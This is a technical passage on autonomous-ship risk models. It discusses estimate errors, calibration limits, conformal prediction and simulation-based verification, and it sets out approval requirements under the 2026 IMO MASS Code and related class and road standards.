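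The second step is fast. Checking a 2 km path every 25 m takes 80 risk calculations, or about 15 milliseconds at the speed Gezer and colleagues measured. The computer should reserve this time before the deadline. If the old plan is still acceptable, the ship can slow down to give the next search more time, as long as this does not leave it in another vessel's path.

The timing of a new observation also matters. In the earlier handover example, a ship at 6 m/s detected an obstacle at 600 m and had 40 seconds before it had to brake. Suppose its planner takes 16.7 seconds per search and has just started one when the obstacle appears. That search does not include the obstacle, so the first plan that accounts for it arrives after 33 seconds, leaving seven seconds before the ship must brake. If the ship instead abandons that search and starts again immediately, it has 23 seconds left.

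A solver can fail to find a safe route even when one exists. Halder and colleagues' level-by-level planner found no permitted plan in 51.3% of their scenarios, largely because it had to discard every sampled trajectory that did worse on a higher-ranked rule. The ship should record whether the solver proved that no option meets the limit or merely failed to find one. If no option meets the limit, more computing time will not help, and the ship needs its fallback or a softer limit. If the solver merely failed to find one, it can keep searching while the ship follows an acceptable plan or carries out the fallback.

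Missed deadlines are likely to occur close together, because heavy traffic can make the search harder and leave less time for it. Designers should therefore measure computing times in the most crowded waters the ship will use, and have it slow down before entering them.

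## How far the estimate can be trusted and what approval requires

The comparisons so far have mostly treated the coastal vessel's risk estimates as exact. If the risk model omits a factor that doubles the risk of each of the four options, the vessel would still use estimates of 20, 8, 2 and 1 in 100,000, but the true risks would be 40, 16, 4 and 2 in 100,000.

| Method | Choice from the estimates | Choice from the true risks |
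|---|---|---|
| Single cost, weight of 5 | C | C |
| Single cost, weight of 0.8 | A | C |
| Risk limit of 10 | B | C |
| Strict priority order | D | D |
| Priority order, tolerance of 8 | B | C |

When the true risks are double the estimates, the ranking stays the same, as in the earlier example of doubled estimates. A strict priority order needs only that ranking, but a limit needs estimates that are accurate near the limit. Here the vessel takes B, whose true risk of 16 exceeds the limit of 10, and nothing on board shows the violation. A single cost needs differences in risk to be the right size relative to differences in time. A weight of 5 on the estimated risks has the same effect as a weight of 2.5 on the true risks, which still selects C. An owner with a weight of 0.8 gets A, but would have chosen C if they had known the true risks.

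An error in one option's risk estimate affects the methods differently. If the true risk of D were 10, because other ships might hit the waiting vessel, correcting the estimate would change only the strict order's choice. With the uncorrected estimate, the strict order would make the vessel wait, at five times the risk of C.

Searching through many options adds another error, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose ten routes all have a true risk of 10, and each estimate is independent and equally likely to be 5 or 15. The estimates are right on average, but there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is 5. A vessel with a risk limit of 8 will therefore almost always find a route that seems to pass, although none does. A planner that examines thousands of points has many more chances to find an underestimate, though errors at neighbouring points are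 probably similar.

### Why accidents are a poor test

A risk model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with the frequencies that actually occur. Weather forecasters can check this within months because it rains often. Serious accidents are too rare. If a ship completes *n* transits without an accident, the highest accident probability *p* consistent with that record at 95% confidence satisfies

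(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. Showing that the risk is below 10 in 100,000 therefore takes about 30,000 transits without an accident, or 30 years at 1,000 transits a year. A vessel whose true risk is 8 meets the limit, but it has only a 9% chance of getting through 30,000 transits without an accident. It would probably fail the test. With one accident on the record, the required number rises to about 47,000.

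A fleet of ten ships would collect the data in three years if they all used the same software in similar waters. The record also becomes harder to interpret when the ships act on their estimates. If a ship slows down whenever the estimate is high and then has no accident, slowing down may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger.

Engineers can check more frequent events instead. In the small Bayesian network from the first section, a ship at high speed detects an obstacle late in 5.4% of encounters. In 1,000 encounters it should have about 54 late detections, give or take 7, so a count of 90 would show that the model is wrong. However, this does not test how often a late detection leads to an accident. Such accidents are still rare, and an error of a factor of three in their estimated frequency would make the accident risk wrong by the same factor.

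A model used for live decisions must separate dangerous conditions from safe ones, as well as being well calibrated. Suppose option B has a risk of 4 in clear weather and 24 in fog, and one transit in five is in fog. A model that always estimates 8 is perfectly calibrated over the year, but with a limit of 10, it would let the vessel take B in fog at more than twice the permitted risk.

### Networks built on judgement

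Analysts rely on experts because there are too few accidents to count. *The Overview of Risk Analysis Methods and Discussion on Their Applicability* (Jovanović, Vladimir and colleagues, 2024) lists missing statistical data, the lack of a standard assessment method and the lack of acceptable risk levels among the challenges for autonomous ships. Utne and colleagues also point to limited operational experience. Records from crewed ships help with some variables, such as wind and traffic, but contain little about how an autonomous ship's software fails.

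Gezer and colleagues set the weights and variances of their uncalibrated network themselves. They suggest improving these values with the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They define the probabilities as degrees of belief based on background knowledge, rather than as counted frequencies. The network does not represent how uncertain that knowledge is, so a 5% probability has the same effect on the route whether it comes from ten years of records or from a guess.

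Some of the network's problems are in its structure, and better numbers would not correct them. The network divides depths of up to 200 m into five equal ranges, so 7 m and 39 m count as the same depth. Separate variables for distance to shore and for a course towards shallow water may partly make up for this. When several ships are nearby, the encounter variables describe only the one with the smallest predicted passing distance. They leave out a second ship that would pass slightly farther away, even if it blocks the only way to avoid the first.

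Reviewers can look for such gaps without waiting for accidents. *Towards an online risk model for autonomous marine systems (AMS)* proposes criteria for assessing whether an online risk model is valid and effective. Reviewers can use criteria like these to find that a model omits an important factor, but not to confirm that its probabilities are right.

### Allowing for errors in the estimate

Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs and records how much the output moves. In the small network, a ship at high speed in dense traffic has 3.9 unsafe route updates per 1,000 encounters. Doubling the inputs has these effects:

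| Change | Unsafe updates per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 |
| Late detection in 30% of encounters instead of 15% | 6.7 |
| Unsafe update after 4% of late detections instead of 2% | 6.9 |
| Unsafe update after 0.2% of timely detections instead of 0.1% | 4.7 |
| All three changes together | 13.4 |

The first two inputs matter most, so the designer should spend the most effort on them. If the ship's limit is 5 per 1,000, a twofold error in either one would be enough to exceed it. The analysis offers no guarantee, because it does not establish how large the errors are. Changing one input at a time also misses the much larger effect of several errors in the same direction.

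Interval probabilities replace each number with a range. Suppose experts are confident only that late detection occurs in 10% to 20% of encounters, and that an unsafe update follows 1% to 4% of late detections and 0.05% to 0.2% of timely ones. The result lies between 1.5 and 9.6 per 1,000. These bounds are guaranteed to hold if every true value lies within its range and the network has the right structure. But the range is too wide to show whether the ship meets a limit of 5 per 1,000. If the ship uses the upper end to be safe, it will often slow down unnecessarily, since all three inputs are unlikely to be at their worst together.

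A distributionally robust limit has to hold for every probability distribution in a chosen set. For example, option B's risk is 4 without fog and 24 in fog, so its overall risk is 8 if the forecast gives a 20% chance of fog. If the designer doubts the forecast and allows for any chance up to 30%, the highest risk is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 24 = 10, so B just meets the limit of 10. If the chance of fog is really 40%, the risk is 12 and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't cover a risk in fog above 24, unless the designer includes that error in the set.

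Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a region around a new prediction. To predict where another vessel will be in a minute, a designer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 past encounters that were not used to build the predictor, and measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions in each.
2. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
3. For a permitted error rate α, take the distance at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where *n* is the number of encounters and the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 10%, this is the 90th distance, which might be 85 m.
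4. Draw a circle with a radius of 85 m around each new prediction.

The circle will contain the other vessel at least 90% of the time, however poor the predictor is and however its errors are distributed. A poor predictor produces a larger circle. The method assumes that the new encounter is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of situations. This assumption fails if the old encounters come from crewed voyages and other crews behave differently around an unmanned ship.

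The guarantee also holds only on average across encounters. If one encounter in ten takes place in fog, the circle could contain the other vessel 95% of the time in clear weather and only 50% of the time in fog, and the total would still exceed 90%. Strict limits also require a lot of data. For a maximum error rate of 10 in 100,000, the method needs at least 9,999 past encounters to give a finite circle.

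Krasowski and colleagues object that designers have to recalibrate conformal prediction when the requirements change. If the past scores measure the margin on a particular rule, such as a 500 m clearance, they no longer apply when the ship enters a canal with different rules. With their own method, pacSTL, the ship can check a new rule against the same predicted regions.

### What a proof covers

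Engineers can prove that a planner never selects an option with an estimated risk above 10. The proof would still hold if every true risk were double the estimate, but the vessel would then take B at a true risk of 16. Showing that the true risk is low is a separate task and, unlike the proof, depends on the quality of the risk model.

*Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships* combines formal verification with a comparison against real operation. Johansen and colleagues used temporal logic and Gaussian processes to verify their supervisory risk controller. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a quantity at untested points, with an uncertainty estimate for each prediction.

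*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) sets out this type of verification for autonomous vessels. Its purpose is to cover more cases than manual testing does and to make the requirements formal. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Write a requirement in signal temporal logic, for example "always stay at least 200 m from a shoal".
2. Simulate a few cases with different conditions, and calculate the robustness, or margin, in each.
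3. Fit a Gaussian process to these margins, so that every untested case has a predicted margin and a standard deviation.
4. Simulate a case where the predicted margin is low or the uncertainty is high, and update the model.
5. Stop when a simulation breaks the requirement, or when all the cases meet it at the required confidence level.

Suppose the model predicts a margin of 50 m in a wind of 15 m/s, with a standard deviation of 30 m. At a confidence level of 99%, the lowest plausible margin is 50 − 2.33 × 30 = −20 m, so the case does not pass yet. The engineers simulate a similar wind and find a margin of 45 m. The updated prediction is 45 m with a standard deviation of 8 m, which raises the lowest plausible margin to 26 m, so the case passes. The 99% applies only to this one case. If 100 independent cases each only just reached that level, the chance that at least one breaks the requirement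 would be 63%.

The confidence level also depends on the statistical model. Gaussian processes usually assume that similar conditions produce similar margins, but a controller that chooses between separate options can behave very differently after a tiny change. If the estimated risk of B rises from 9.9 to 10.1, a vessel with a limit of 10 switches to C, and its distance from the nearest shoal may change by hundreds of metres. The simulations could therefore miss failures that occur only in a narrow range of conditions. Extra tests near every limit and switching threshold would reduce this problem.

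Johansen and colleagues then compared the controller with an existing crewed ship, using experimental data from two coastal routes. The controller's speed and manoeuvring were similar to the crew's. This is useful evidence that the controller does nothing obviously unreasonable, and other mariners can more easily predict an autonomous ship that behaves like a crewed one. But two routes are far too few to measure accident risk. The crew may also have good reasons for its speed that the controller does not account for, so the two could behave very differently on a third route.

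### The IMO code

The main international text is IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which is not mandatory. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), and invited governments to put it into effect on 1 July 2026. The code covers cargo ships subject to SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, but excludes high-speed cargo craft and warships. The committee also invited governments to apply it as far as practicable to autonomous ships below 500 gross tonnage, which might include the coastal vessel.

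Sources disagree about when a mandatory version will follow. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reported that it could come as early as 2028. IIMS's *Landmark support for shipping innovation with publication of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* describes a two-year phase for gaining experience and says the mandatory version should be in force by 2032. The 2028 date may refer to the end of that phase.

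The code's basic standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but the code does not state that level as a number. The applicant has to agree the evaluation criteria with the flag state's administration. If crewed ships on a route had 5 serious accidents per 100,000 transits, it would take about 60,000 accident-free transits to show statistically that an autonomous ship is no worse. The evidence will therefore have to come mostly from analysis, simulation and tests of individual systems.

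Under the code, the risk assessment should cover the whole intended operational envelope, including software failures, cyber incidents and events that affect several systems at once. Designers should eliminate hazards where possible and otherwise protect against them with independent layers, in proportion to the risk. If the operation changes, they should repeat the affected part of the assessment, as may be necessary when a control centre approved for one ship takes on a second.

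The code distinguishes the envelope of the whole ship from the operational design domain of each system. Suppose the coastal vessel's radar leaves its design domain in heavy rain. If the vessel can continue safely at 6 knots within its own envelope, it is in a degraded state under the code. If it cannot, it should enter a predefined fallback state. If the fallback also fails, contingency plans apply. The fallback needs its own risk assessment, which may show that the ship needs more than one independent fallback available at all times.

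Under these provisions, all software should have a well-defined design domain, and each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within that domain. The vessel should therefore be able to detect when conditions are outside the range its risk model covers.

Approval has five steps: preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing and other verification, final approval, and operation. A ship can start operating under a provisional certificate while its full-scale tests continue, but only in the area and for the period that the administration sets. Remote operators should take part in the validation. The ship should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. Major modifications, which can include software updates, require an additional survey. An owner who wants to recalibrate the risk model or change its weight every month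 should therefore agree on a procedure with the administration in advance.

IMO describes the code as technology neutral. The code refers to STPA and several other risk assessment methods without recommending one, and it does not specify how a ship should weigh a live estimate against time. But it requires the ship to follow the COLREGs and have a fallback, so a designer cannot rely on a weight, a limit or a priority order alone. An action to avoid a collision or grounding also should not lead to another situation with "intolerable risk", meaning risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable.

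That last provision works like a risk limit, although it has no number. A system that minimises a single cost could comply, but its owner would have to show that saving time never makes an intolerable manoeuvre the lowest-cost option. This could be difficult, because such a system lets the coastal vessel take more dangerous manoeuvres when the alternative is a longer wait. Adding an absolute risk limit would make compliance much easier to show.

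### Class guidance and road standards

The classification society DNV covers autonomous and remotely operated vessels in its guideline DNV-CG-0264, whose current edition dates from December 2024. According to Gezer and colleagues, the guideline aims for safety comparable to or better than that of crewed vessels and, like the IMO code, requires verification that an operation is safe enough.

Two road standards deal more directly with the problem of a wrong estimate. ISO 21448, published in 2022, concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a risk model may underestimate the danger of fog while the computer and sensors work as designed. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The IMO code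 has a similar but broader requirement to consider systemic hazards, which can come from flaws or oversights in a system's structure.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not prescribe a technology or a number of test miles. Developers also have to define indicators that show during operation whether the argument's assumptions still hold. For a ship, one indicator could be the rate of late detections. If the safety case assumes 54 per 1,000 encounters and the fleet records 90, the owner has to revise the argument without waiting for an accident. Neither road standard prescribes a single cost, a limit or a priority order.

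### A safety case for each method

The IMO code calls for an operating concept, a risk assessment and a verification plan. It does not call for a safety case by name, but an applicant could use a safety-case argument to connect these three items. What that argument must show depends on how the ship uses its risk estimate.

| Method | Main claim | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Single cost | The cheapest option is acceptably safe throughout the envelope | Showing that a long delay never justifies a dangerous option |
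| Risk limit | Every option that passes is acceptably safe | Showing that estimates near the limit are accurate |
| Priority order | The ship takes the safest option, or one nearly as safe | Showing that even the safest option is safe enough |
| Rules | A ship that follows the rules is acceptably safe | Showing that the hazard analysis missed nothing important |
| Change of mode | The fallback takes over in time and succeeds | Showing that one fault cannot disable both the normal system and the fallback |

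Most of the evidence for rules and fallbacks concerns distances, speeds and equipment, which engineers can test directly. The other three methods depend on a risk model that engineers may never be able to confirm with accident data. Their safety cases are stronger if evidence besides the model also supports the claim about accident risk.

Independent layers can make such a claim testable. Suppose the normal system puts the vessel in danger on 1 transit in 1,000, and the fallback fails in 1 of every 100 such cases. If the two failures are independent, the accident risk is 1 in 100,000 per transit. Supporting that figure directly at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 accident-free transits. Supporting each layer's failure rate separately would take about 3,000 transits without a dangerous failure of the normal system and 300 successful tests of the fallback. This is feasible, especially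 if a validated simulator can supply some of the transits and tests.

The fallback reduces the risk this much only if its failures are independent of the normal system's. If one in ten failures of the normal system comes from a blocked radar that also disables the fallback, the risk rises to about 11 in 100,000, above the coastal vessel's limit of 10. Testing the fallback 300 times with a working radar would not reveal this. The applicant would have to repeat the tests with the radar blocked, or give the fallback its own sensor.
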